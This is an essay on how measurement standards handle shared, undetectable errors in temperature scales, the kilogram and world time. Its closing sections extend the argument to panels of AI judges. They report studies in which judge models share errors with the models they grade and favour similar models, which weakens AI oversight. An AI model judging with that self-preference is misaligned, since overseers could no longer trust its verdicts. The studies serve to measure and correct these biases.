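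A European project has set up a stricter comparison of gas methods between 4 and 300 K, with publication due by August 2026. Laboratories calibrate the same resistance thermometers by different methods without seeing the thermometers' earlier calibrations. Daniell had no such protection when he improved his platinum pyrometer, because Prinsep had already published a figure for silver that could have influenced him. But the project's methods all use gases, so they are less independent of one another than of noise thermometry.

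Some checks on AI work, such as running a program to see whether its output is correct, are like primary methods because they need no second judge.

### Why the 1990 scale keeps numbers that are slightly wrong

When metrologists adopted the 1990 scale, they generally believed it matched true thermodynamic temperature to within 1 mK. Soon afterwards, a recalculation of Russian gas thermometer data suggested that the scale was off by up to 10 mK at temperatures above 80 K. Measurements with acoustic thermometers later supported this.

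The gas thermometer worked by measuring pressure in a vessel of known volume, so its users had to know how much the vessel expanded as it warmed. They estimated this from small samples of the metal. But metal may expand more in one direction than another, and the finished vessel's welds can strain it out of shape. Gavioso and colleagues note that measuring the vessel itself with microwaves can avoid the problem. As with Wedgwood's clay, the samples gave good results in tests, but the tests differed from the actual use.

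The committee has not corrected the fixed points. Their values are exact by definition and stay the same while the scale is in force, even if research shows that they are biased.

The 1990 scale does not change a metal's official freezing point after each new experiment, because its users mainly need the same milk to give the same reading in every laboratory and every year. If the official value changed each time, a reading from last year might differ from this year's for no physical reason, and two laboratories could disagree because only one had adopted the latest revision. A constant bias in the scale makes no difference to a dairy that chose its recipe and checks its milk by that same scale.

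People who need thermodynamic temperature can add a correction to the temperature measured on the scale. Metrologists publish the best estimates of the difference between the two, with uncertainties, and can revise these estimates as often as they like without changing the scale. In the latest revision, for temperatures below 335 K, Steur, Tew and colleagues reduced the uncertainty of the difference at 70 K from 1.9 mK to 0.18 mK.

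Eventually the errors become inconvenient enough that metrologists replace the whole scale. The first scale dates from 1927, and its replacements from 1948, 1968 and 1990. So thermometry uses traceability and epistemic iteration in turn. While a scale is in force, everyone traces their calibrations to it. Meanwhile, metrologists use primary thermometers, calibrated with help from the scale, to find faults that the next scale can correct.

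### Twenty-one laboratories and the wrong water

Each national institute keeps its own standards, so the institutes run *key comparisons* to check that a kelvin in Turin is the same as a kelvin in Tokyo. In a key comparison, they measure the same object or linked objects. From 2002 to 2004, they compared their versions of the triple point of water, which then defined the kelvin.

A triple-point cell is a sealed glass vessel of very pure water with a well down the middle for a thermometer. The operator freezes a layer of ice around the well and waits at least a week for it to settle. *Final Report on CCT-K7* (Stock, Solve and colleagues, 2006) describes how each laboratory measured one of its cells against its national reference, then sent that cell to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, where staff measured every cell against the same two reference cells. The laboratories then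 checked their returned cells for changes.

The highest and lowest of the 21 national references differed by 171 µK. That difference is negligible for the dairy, whose uncertainty is more than a hundred times larger, but many of the laboratories had claimed uncertainties of 20 to 50 µK. The results also formed two overlapping clusters about 100 µK apart, with 18 laboratories in the cooler one and three (from New Zealand, South Africa and Canada) in the warmer one.

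The cause was the water's mix of *isotopes*, which are variants of an element whose atoms differ in mass. Water with more of the heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen has a slightly higher triple point. Distillation removes some of the heavy hydrogen, so the triple point of purified water tends to be too low.

A supplement to the 1990 scale had recommended water with "substantially the isotopic composition of ocean water". But the text of the scale didn't mention isotopes, although an earlier scale had. Most laboratories made no correction for the isotopes in their water, including three that had an isotope analysis.

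Later accounts disagree about how many laboratories had followed the ocean-water recommendation. Peruzzi and colleagues give two in one chapter and three in another, while Dedyulin, Peruzzi and colleagues (2024), in *From CCT-K7 to CCT-K7.2021*, give three. Stock and colleagues explain why both numbers appear. New Zealand and Canada analysed their water and corrected for its composition. South Africa made no correction, but two of its three reference cells were of a make whose water was often close to ocean water. Nobody had analysed the water in those cells, and Stock and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement with New Zealand's and Canada's results might be accidental.

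Better evidence that isotopes were responsible comes from the three laboratories that had an analysis but hadn't used it. Stock and colleagues applied the missing corrections. The table gives each result as a difference from the Bureau's reference cells, in µK:

| Laboratory | As submitted | Based on ocean water |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 117 | 117 |
| South Africa | 105 | 105 (presumed) |
| Canada | 85 | 85 |
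| Singapore | 34 | 104 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 90 |
| Italy | −15 | 59 |

All three moved towards the warm group. Singapore and Italy moved by 70 µK or slightly more. Their corrections were calculated from the isotopes in their water, without new temperature readings, though Italy had to assume the composition for two of its four cells. The United Kingdom's result is weaker evidence because its isotope correction was only 10 µK. The rest of its move came from switching to the only one of its cells whose isotopes had been analysed. The Bureau had measured that cell at 80 µK above its own reference cells. The standard deviation of these six results is 20 µK, compared with 50 µK for the original 21.

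By the ocean-water standard, the majority's average was 86 µK too low. If 18 laboratories had made independent errors of about 50 µK each, their average would typically have been wrong by only about 12 µK. But averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and every significant known fault in a triple-point cell, including impurities, leftover air and missing heavy isotopes, makes the cell colder.

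A laboratory's own checks could easily miss this. China's institute compared cells filled with water from different sources, found that they agreed within 30 µK and concluded that isotopes had very little effect. Agreement between those cells would also be expected if all the water had lost a similar amount of heavy hydrogen. (Its reference was about 60 µK below the ocean-water value, roughly the size of its stated uncertainty.)

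The participants then had to choose an official reference value. Some argued for the ocean-water result and called it unscientific to average two different populations. Most preferred the simple mean, because a value based on three laboratories would not represent the group and the authority of the supplement was unclear. The group adopted the mean but stated that it was not the best estimate of the true value. The mean had a standard uncertainty of 11 µK and was about 73 µK below the ocean-water result. New Zealand, which had characterised its cells most completely, was further from the mean than any of the other 20 participants.

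The majority's position has some merit. The definition of the kelvin referred to the triple point of "water" without saying which water, so part of the dispute was about what to measure. Temperature measurements and isotope analyses could show why the laboratories disagreed, but somebody still had to choose the water. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) did so in October 2005. Its *Clarification of the definition of the kelvin, unit of thermodynamic temperature* (2005) specified water with the isotopic composition of standard ocean water, which has about 156 atoms of heavy hydrogen for every million ordinary hydrogen atoms.

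The institutes repeated the comparison in 2021–2022, and Canada's laboratory measured all the cells. The two clusters had disappeared, and the range had fallen to 111 µK. Eleven of the 15 laboratories had corrected all their reference cells for isotopes, and two more had corrected some of them. Dedyulin and colleagues estimate that the reference value rose by about 66 µK, close to the 73 µK by which the old mean had been too low.

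A range tends to shrink with fewer participants, so the standard deviation is a fairer comparison. It fell from 50 to 28 µK. Stock and colleagues had predicted about 25 µK if every laboratory corrected for isotopes. Isotope corrections may not explain the whole drop, because most laboratories had also bought newer cells made of fused silica, which contaminates the water less than ordinary laboratory glass. The comparison also lost several unstable cells, and three laboratories withdrew because they could not supply a replacement. The participants excluded a fourth laboratory, Russia's, for political reasons.

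The new results varied no more than their stated uncertainties would predict. Peruzzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the community understands its cells very well, which seems fair. But the test detects only disagreement, so it would miss an error the laboratories share, and New Zealand's laboratory was still the only one to correct its reference cells for chemical impurities. That correction was 24 µK in the first comparison. It should be smaller for the new silica cells, but impurities, like missing isotopes, always make a cell too cold.

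## How the kilogram moved from a metal cylinder to two independent experiments

A laboratory that doubts its triple-point cell can make another from fresh water. Until 2019 nobody could make a new primary standard for the kilogram, because the kilogram was defined as the mass of one object, the international prototype. The prototype is a cylinder of platinum and iridium, about 39 mm tall and wide, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, after its French name) keeps in a vault near Paris.

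The kilogram was defined as the mass of the prototype, so the prototype could not be wrong. If someone had scraped a gram off it, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have risen by about 0.1%.

### Fifty micrograms that nobody could assign

The prototype replaced an older platinum cylinder, which supposedly had the mass of a litre of water. Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, describes how metrologists compared three new cylinders with the old one around 1880 and chose the one whose mass was identical. By 1939 the old cylinder had lost about 430 micrograms (µg) in 58 years, and nobody knows how much it had lost before the match. (A microgram is a billionth of a kilogram.)

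The new alloy was harder, and people expected it to be more stable. In a history of the bureau written in the 1920s, Guillaume concluded from the early comparisons that the kilogram would be stable to within 10 µg for 10,000 years.

The bureau kept several copies of the prototype and distributed others to member countries. The comparison that ended in 1992 showed that six of seven copies kept at the bureau had become heavier relative to the prototype since their first calibration, most by about 50 µg in a century. Twenty-two of 27 other copies had also become heavier. Of the five that had become lighter, two were obviously damaged.

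A balance shows only the difference between two masses. If a copy matched the prototype in 1889 and was 50 µg heavier than it a century later, the copy may have gained 50 µg, the prototype may have lost 50 µg, or the copy may have gained 200 µg while the prototype gained 150 µg. Adding the same amount to every cylinder's mass leaves every comparison unchanged, so making more copies would not have shown how much each cylinder had changed.

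The copies had the same composition and much the same treatment, so they could have changed together, though a change in the prototype alone seems a simpler explanation than a change in dozens of copies. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either change. One metrologist had wondered whether the prototype aged differently because the bureau first stored it in a partial vacuum, under an extra glass bell. CIPM's *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1993) refers to the "fundamental impossibility" of drawing definite conclusions from these comparisons and recommends developing independent methods.

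The cylinders gathered dirt, so the committee decided that "the mass of the prototype" in the kilogram's definition meant its mass just after a standard wash with solvent and steam.

### Wear that the working standards had in common

The bureau left the prototype in its safe from 1992 to 2014 and used a set of working standards for everyday calibrations. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that when the bureau took the prototype out again, every working standard had lost mass relative to it, by between 18 and 88 µg. The bureau had noticed the standards drifting apart from one another, but it could not detect the loss they shared.

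As a result, the bureau was giving other laboratories' weights mass values that were 35 µg too high. If a standard is lighter than its certificate states, anything that balances it gets too high a value. The year before, the bureau had put its uncertainty at 7 µg.

The standards that the bureau had used most often had lost the most mass, so Stock suspected wear. Measurements of the cylinders kept in storage support this. After washing, the prototype's six official copies had changed relative to it by only 1 µg on average since 1992, and so had a cylinder that the French Academy of Sciences had kept unused in Paris. The old trend of 50 µg a century would have produced a change of about 10 µg over that period, so it had not continued.

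The bureau then sorted its twelve working standards into three groups, which Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, describes:

- Six are for current use, several times a year.
- Three are for limited use. They come out once a year to check the first six.
- Three are for exceptional use. They come out every five years, after a wash, to check the other three.

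If handling wears the metal away, the standards used more often will lose mass relative to those used less. The bureau deliberately varies how often it uses each standard to test this, just as Regnault changed the glass of his thermometers.

Dirt is harder to detect this way because it also builds up on a cylinder that nobody touches. The bureau first took out the exceptional-use standards in 2019, and washing removed about 9 µg from them. It concluded that the other standards had gathered dirt at a similar rate and corrected their values by 8 µg. But all twelve are made of the same alloy, and if the alloy slowly changed, using them on different schedules could not reveal it.

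### Weighing with electricity

BIPM's *SI Brochure* gives the definition of the kilogram in force since May 2019. That definition sets the *Planck constant*, h, which relates the energy of a particle of light to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram metre squared per second, and the metre and the second have their own definitions, so fixing h fixes the kilogram.

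Physicists obtained the value of h by measuring it with weights traceable to the prototype, which kept the new kilogram as close as they could to the old one. This is epistemic iteration again, since the cylinder helped establish the standard now used to measure its mass. When the definition changed, the prototype's mass acquired an uncertainty of 10 µg.

Laboratories now have two primary methods for the kilogram, meaning methods that need no reference weight. The first uses a *Kibble balance*, which weighs an object against an electrical force. A coil of wire hangs from the balance in a magnetic field. A current I in the coil produces a force BLI, where B is the strength of the field and L is the length of the wire. The operator adjusts the current until this force supports the object's weight, which is its mass m times the local acceleration of gravity g:

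mg = BLI

It is very hard to measure B and L accurately enough, so the operator does a second experiment that makes this unnecessary. Moving the same coil through the same field at speed v generates a voltage U = BLv. Dividing the first equation by the second removes BL:

m = UI/(gv)

Suppose the coil generates 1 volt when it moves at 2 mm per second, and that supporting the object takes 19.62 milliamps. If g is 9.81 metres per second squared, the mass is (1 × 0.01962)/(9.81 × 0.002), or 1 kg.

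The Planck constant enters through the electrical measurements. A superconducting device produces voltages that are a whole number times a frequency times h/2e, where e is the charge of the electron. Another quantum device provides a resistance equal to h/e² divided by a whole number. The operator finds the current by dividing a voltage by a resistance, so UI is the product of two voltages divided by a resistance. The two voltages contribute (h/2e)² and the resistance contributes h/e², so e cancels and h/4 remains. In Stock (2023), in *Report from the BIPM mass laboratory*, the final equation is

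m/h = n₁n₂f₁f₂/(4rgv)

where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, f₁ and f₂ are frequencies, and r describes the resistor. Nothing on the right-hand side requires a kilogram.

The method assumes that the quantum devices obey their formulas and that BL is the same in both experiments. The operator also has to know the strength of gravity at the exact position of the weight, including the effect of the tides, and keep the force and the motion vertical. Alignment can be a large source of error. Türkiye's laboratory recently added motors that tilt and shift its magnet, which cut its alignment uncertainty from 40 to 22 µg.

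### Counting atoms

The other method, *X-ray crystal density*, finds the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by counting its atoms. Silicon atoms in a crystal form a regular pattern of tiny identical cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. X-rays give the side of a cube, a, and laser measurements of the sphere's diameter give its volume, V. The number of atoms is then

N = 8V/a³

A one-kilogram silicon sphere contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms. Physicists know the mass of a silicon atom very accurately in terms of the Planck constant, h, so they multiply that mass by the number of atoms to get the mass of the crystal. They then correct for missing and foreign atoms and add the mass of the thin surface layer of oxide and other material.

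Ordinary silicon contains three isotopes, and an error in their proportions would change the average mass of an atom, much as the isotopes in water shifted its triple point. The spheres are therefore made almost entirely of silicon-28. The method also assumes that the spacing of the atoms is the same throughout the crystal.

The two methods differ far more than two platinum cylinders do, so their agreement is much better evidence. A tilted coil would affect only one method, and an overlooked layer of oxide on a sphere would affect only the other. The methods do overlap a little, because both use lasers to measure length and both require most laboratories to transfer the result from one object to another and between vacuum and air.

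Laboratories that use the same method share more data and calibrations than laboratories that use different methods. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes ten participants in the 2024 comparison, three of which used spheres. Chinese Taipei's laboratory measured only the surface layer of its sphere. It took the volume of the crystal, the spacing and mass of the atoms and the correction for defects from Germany's laboratory, which had also calibrated the samples used in the surface measurement. Its result was therefore more like a second German result than an independent one.

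The organisers left Chinese Taipei's result out of the official average only because Chinese Taipei is not a member state of the BIPM. The result's large uncertainty would have limited its weight to about 3% anyway.

Japan's laboratory is more independent, since it measured both the volume and the surface of its sphere. But it took its values for the spacing and mass of the atoms from an earlier international project, which also made one of Germany's two spheres.

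### Why Canada's kilogram was heavier than Germany's

The two methods did not agree as well as metrologists had hoped. They had eight measurements of the Planck constant when they fixed its value in 2017. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2020) note in *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations* that two of the more precise ones, one from an American Kibble balance and one from silicon spheres, differed by four times their combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, a given pair would differ by at least that much about one time in 16,000.

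The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities, which advises on the kilogram, went ahead with the redefinition. It expected the value of the constant to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. But it asked laboratories to use a single agreed value for the kilogram until their experiments gave consistent results, and the bureau began a series of key comparisons.

In each one, a laboratory uses its own experiment to find the mass of one or two weights, then sends them to the bureau. Staff there compare all the weights with the same platinum cylinders. The cylinders have to be stable for this, but their assigned masses don't have to be right.

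Canada, with a Kibble balance, and Germany, with spheres, had the two smallest uncertainties in 2019. On average, Canada's values for its weights were 3.4 µg below the bureau's, with a standard uncertainty of 11.8 µg. Germany's were 39.9 µg below, with an uncertainty of 12.8 µg. The gap between them was 36.5 µg, and if their errors were independent, its uncertainty was

√(11.8² + 12.8²) ≈ 17.4 µg

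So the gap was 2.1 times its uncertainty, which would happen by chance about once in 28 times. The table repeats the calculation for the later comparisons (masses in µg, with standard uncertainties in brackets):

| Comparison | Canada | Germany | Gap | Gap divided by its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −3.4 (11.8) | −39.9 (12.8) | 36.5 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 3.8 (11.2) | −46.3 (14.2) | 50.1 | 2.8 |
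| 2024 | 9.5 (11.8) | −18.5 (13.7) | 28.0 | 1.5 |

In 2021 the nine results passed the usual overall test of consistency, even though the two most precise ones clearly disagreed. The test divides each result's distance from the average by its uncertainty, squares the answers and adds them up. The total was 8.9, and the limit for nine results is 15.5. Each added laboratory raises the limit, but one with a large uncertainty usually adds little to the total, so including it can let the results pass despite a disagreement between others. BIPM called it "problematic" that the average depended mostly on two results that disagreed, Canada's with 44% of the weight and Germany's with 27%.

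Before the 2024 comparison, Germany's laboratory found a mistake in how it measured the surface layer of its spheres. It measures this layer partly by making the atoms there give off X-rays. Its analysis had overestimated the background of scattered X-rays and so underestimated the oxygen on the surface. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the layer, and a related correction added another 1 µg. Old data suggest that the mistake had affected the 2019 and 2021 results in a similar way.

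Without the 15 µg correction, the gap in 2024 would have been about 43 µg, or 2.4 times its uncertainty. The correction explains only about half of the 28 µg rise in Germany's result, but the rest is no larger than its uncertainty.

Japan's laboratory also counts atoms, but it measured the surface layer with different techniques. Its results were 23 µg above Germany's in 2019 and 38 µg above in 2021, which was early evidence of a fault in Germany's measurements rather than in the method. The evidence was weak because Japan's own uncertainty was over 20 µg. In 2024, after the correction, the two results were 3 µg apart.

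As with Daniell's second platinum pyrometer, Germany's new result is weaker evidence of agreement than it would have been if nobody had known about the gap. But the error in the X-ray analysis was a specific fault that people can check without knowing Canada's result. Canada's result has risen in each comparison, and in 2024 it was 20.2 µg above the average, slightly more than twice the uncertainty of that difference.

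Two other puzzles remain. Germany's laboratory sends the bureau a platinum cylinder and a silicon sphere, and the laboratory and the bureau disagree about the difference in mass between the two objects. The disagreement was 24 µg in 2019, 14 µg in 2021 and about 12 µg in 2024, and attempts to explain it have failed. In 2024, China's results for its two weights were inconsistent by 195 µg. Nobody found out why, and China and the bureau agreed to exclude the weight whose result was far from everyone else's.

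### The negotiated kilogram

In principle, any country with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere could now issue its own kilogram. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022), in *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*, calculate that if laboratories had done so with the experiments of 2017, their kilograms would have differed by up to 70 µg. Based on the 2021 results, the Canadian laboratory would have certified the same weight as 50 µg heavier than the German one would have, though both stated uncertainties of less than 15 µg.

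Instead, laboratories use a *consensus value*, which BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes as the world's best estimate of the kilogram. After each comparison, the bureau calculates a reference value from the results, giving more weight to those with smaller uncertainties. The consensus value is based on the mean of the last three reference values, so one unusual comparison can't move it very far.

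*Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives the latest calculation. The reference values for 2019, 2021 and 2024 were −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 µg, relative to the mass unit that the bureau's cylinders preserve from the old prototype. Their mean is −14.9 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, so adopting the mean would have changed it by 7.9 µg. The committee's rules allow it to limit a change to 5 µg, which it did, and the consensus value has been −12 µg since 1 March 2026. A weight that would have been exactly 1 kg by the old prototype is now 1 kg minus 12 µg.

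The consensus value has moved from −2 in 2021 to −7 and then −12, while the reference values have moved the other way, towards zero. They moved in opposite directions because older results dropped out of the consensus average. The first consensus value included the prototype, at 0, and a trial comparison from 2016, at about +12. The prototype dropped out in 2023 and the trial in 2026. If the next comparison gives −10.7 again, the mean of the last three will be −12.2, almost exactly the value the committee reached by limiting the change.

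The limit is meant to keep the kilogram steady while laboratories improve their experiments and join or leave the comparisons, much as the 1990 temperature scale keeps its fixed points unchanged while it is in force. The 2.9 µg difference between −12 µg and −14.9 µg is also small compared with the consensus value's uncertainty of 20 µg.

The committee chose the 20 µg uncertainty as typical of a mature experiment, and it is large enough to bring the most precise results into agreement. The formula for the uncertainty of the mean of the three reference values gives 4.7 µg, but it relies on the laboratories' stated uncertainties, and the gap between the Canadian and German results was a reason to doubt those.

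The most precise laboratories had to increase their published uncertainties as a result. The bureau can compare a platinum weight with the old prototype's mass to within about 6 µg, but it now has to state an uncertainty of 21 µg on the certificate for the same weight. In exchange, the new definition makes it possible for an experiment to show that a laboratory's kilogram is wrong, which was impossible for the laboratory that held the prototype.

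The bureau still uses the platinum cylinders as a stable link between one reference value and the next, because years pass between comparisons and laboratories rebuild their experiments in the meantime. Someone who replaces one AI judge with another needs a similar link. Because of the three-group rota, Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty in the cylinders' stability from 2019 to 2025 at only 5 µg.

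The committee will stop using a consensus value when the experiments agree well enough. At least five experiments, covering both methods, must be consistent over two comparisons in a row, and at least three of them must have uncertainties of 20 µg or less. The consensus value must also be within 5 µg of the latest reference value, which it now is. But in 2024 only the American, Canadian and German experiments had uncertainties below 20 µg, so the committee needs all three. Canada's result was also the furthest from the average relative to its uncertainty.

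## World time and panels of AI judges: averaging without a master instrument

The consensus value of the kilogram is based on about ten experiments at a time. World time, officially called *Coordinated Universal Time* (UTC), is an average of about 450 atomic clocks, none of which is the master clock. The BIPM has overseen UTC since the 1980s.

### A time scale that arrives a month late

NIST's *How Do We Know What Time It Is?* describes the clocks, which belong to roughly 90 laboratories. Hydrogen masers tick very steadily but not at quite the right rate, while commercial caesium clocks are more accurate but less steady. The laboratories send their readings to the BIPM, which gives each clock a weight and calculates an average.

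The BIPM has no master clock, so it judges each clock by its past behaviour relative to the average. Suppose clock A loses 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) against the average every day, while clock B gains 5 one day and loses 8 the next. Clock A should get more weight, because a constant loss is easy to correct for. The weights used to depend on how stable each clock was, but the International Association of Geodesy (IAG) reports that since January 2014 they have depended on how predictable it is. A clock that slows by the same amount every month is unstable but predictable, so its readings are still useful.

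UTC is not available in real time. Laboratories run their own versions of it, and once a month the BIPM tells them how far those versions were from UTC. According to Observatoire de Paris' *Bulletin H 696*, dated 14 January 2026, the Paris version was within 0.5 nanoseconds of UTC on the dates checked between 30 November and 15 December 2025. Before the monthly figures come out, laboratories have a weekly estimate, which BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* puts within a few nanoseconds of the final result.

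Isaac quotes Tal's study of this system. The weighting "promotes clocks that are stable relative to each other", and Tal takes its success to show primarily a regularity in how the instruments behave, rather than in the world outside them. As with the platinum cylinders, comparing the clocks with each other can't reveal a change they all share.

Isaac doubts that producing UTC is measurement at all, because the definition of the second already fixes its length, leaving no unknown value to find, and because the purpose of UTC is to coordinate what people do around the world. This seems right about the time of day, since the average cannot be wrong if everyone agrees to set their clocks by it. But the average's seconds might be longer or shorter than the defined second, and comparing the contributing clocks with one another can't reveal that difference.

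### The few clocks that check the average

The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation corresponding to a particular change of state in a caesium atom. The best instruments for applying this definition are *caesium fountains*, which toss a cloud of very cold caesium atoms upwards and tune a microwave signal to them. The definition refers to an atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory can reach, so the operators use physical theory to correct for the difference.

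Fountains are expensive and can't run reliably every day. NIST runs its two for days or weeks at a time. In October 2025, BIPM counted about 11 operating worldwide, the best of them accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶. An error of that size would put a clock off by 3 nanoseconds after a year. A commercial caesium clock, accurate to about one part in 10¹⁴, would be off by about 300 nanoseconds.

The BIPM says it designs the weighted average for long-term stability and doesn't try to match the official second. It then compares the average's rate with the fountains and other high-quality standards, corrects the rate if it is fast or slow, and reports the correction in its monthly bulletin. The corrected scale is International Atomic Time, which differs from UTC only by a whole number of seconds.

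The correction has mattered in practice because the uncorrected average used to drift relative to the primary standards. In August 2011 the BIPM changed the formula that predicts each clock's rate, and IAG reports that the drift disappeared. The problem was in a formula that the BIPM applied to all the clocks, so adding more clocks of the same kinds would not have removed the drift.

Fountains could share an error too. *Optical clocks* give some protection because they use other atoms, such as strontium, and light instead of microwaves. Observatoire de Paris' *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a strontium clock in Paris helped to calibrate atomic time for a year, with an uncertainty of about two parts in 10¹⁶. The best optical clocks have uncertainties below one part in 10¹⁸, but they can't realise the present second any better than caesium does, because the second is defined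 by caesium. Metrologists plan to redefine the second using optical clocks. This would be another epistemic iteration, since they have used caesium to establish the frequencies of the clocks that will replace it.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Many panels of AI judges have nothing like a fountain. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) had five models from different companies answer 25 prompts and rank all five anonymous answers, including their own. Over five runs, Claude came first with an average score of 3.49 and Mistral came last with 2.33, where 3 is the middle. Khan states that the scores reflect the models' preferences, not which answers are correct. Isaac's point about UTC applies here, because an average of five models' preferences can't be wrong about what those models prefer on average.

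Most people who use a panel want to know which answers are good, and they expect the judges' individual mistakes to cancel out. How far they cancel depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

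m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. Ninety such judges count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 2. (The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where respondents who resemble one another cause the same problem.)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 judges with independent errors.

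The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent, even after accounting for differences in difficulty between pairs. On a second set of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers.

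People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn at random from those who labelled the sentences would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them made would have been recorded as the correct answer.

A much larger panel does no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of human labels as Kohli and found that 32 judges counted as 2.0 to 2.2 judges. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split among three answers. By that measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

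Researchers who ignore the correlation between judges' votes can draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare better and worse answers. From one category, they repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons, or 1,000 votes. They found a statistically significant difference between the answers in 79% of the samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation. In mathematics and one other category, this choice changed the result in at most 2% of samples.

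### When the judge shares the mistake

A shared error does more damage if the judge shares it with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement is natural, since question writers try to make wrong answers tempting.

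Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Researchers already knew that AI judges tend to prefer their own output, a bias called *self-preference*. Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's actual accuracy and how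 similar its answers were to each judge's.

Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give each answer.

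All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. Accuracy explains part of the pattern, since good judges resemble good models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Leaving a judge out of the ranking therefore doesn't remove the bias if similar models are still included.

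### Do judges from different developers help?

Building a panel from several companies' models, the usual remedy, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9.

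Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and nearly 7 on the larger one. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

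Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, and found that the errors of the two types were correlated too. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

Mixing strong and weak judges does more for independence. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers, using three Gemini models, three top models from other companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and five small models that anyone can download:

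| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | ρ | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six large and five small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of judges, because a large and a small model's errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But it raised the majority's accuracy by only 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, and the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better still, despite having the lowest effective number in the table. On 300 pairs about safety, where the large models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. The effective number describes how far errors cancel, but a panel of poor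 judges with independent errors can still be worse than one good judge.

Li and colleagues also improved panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They needed human labels to find these replacements.

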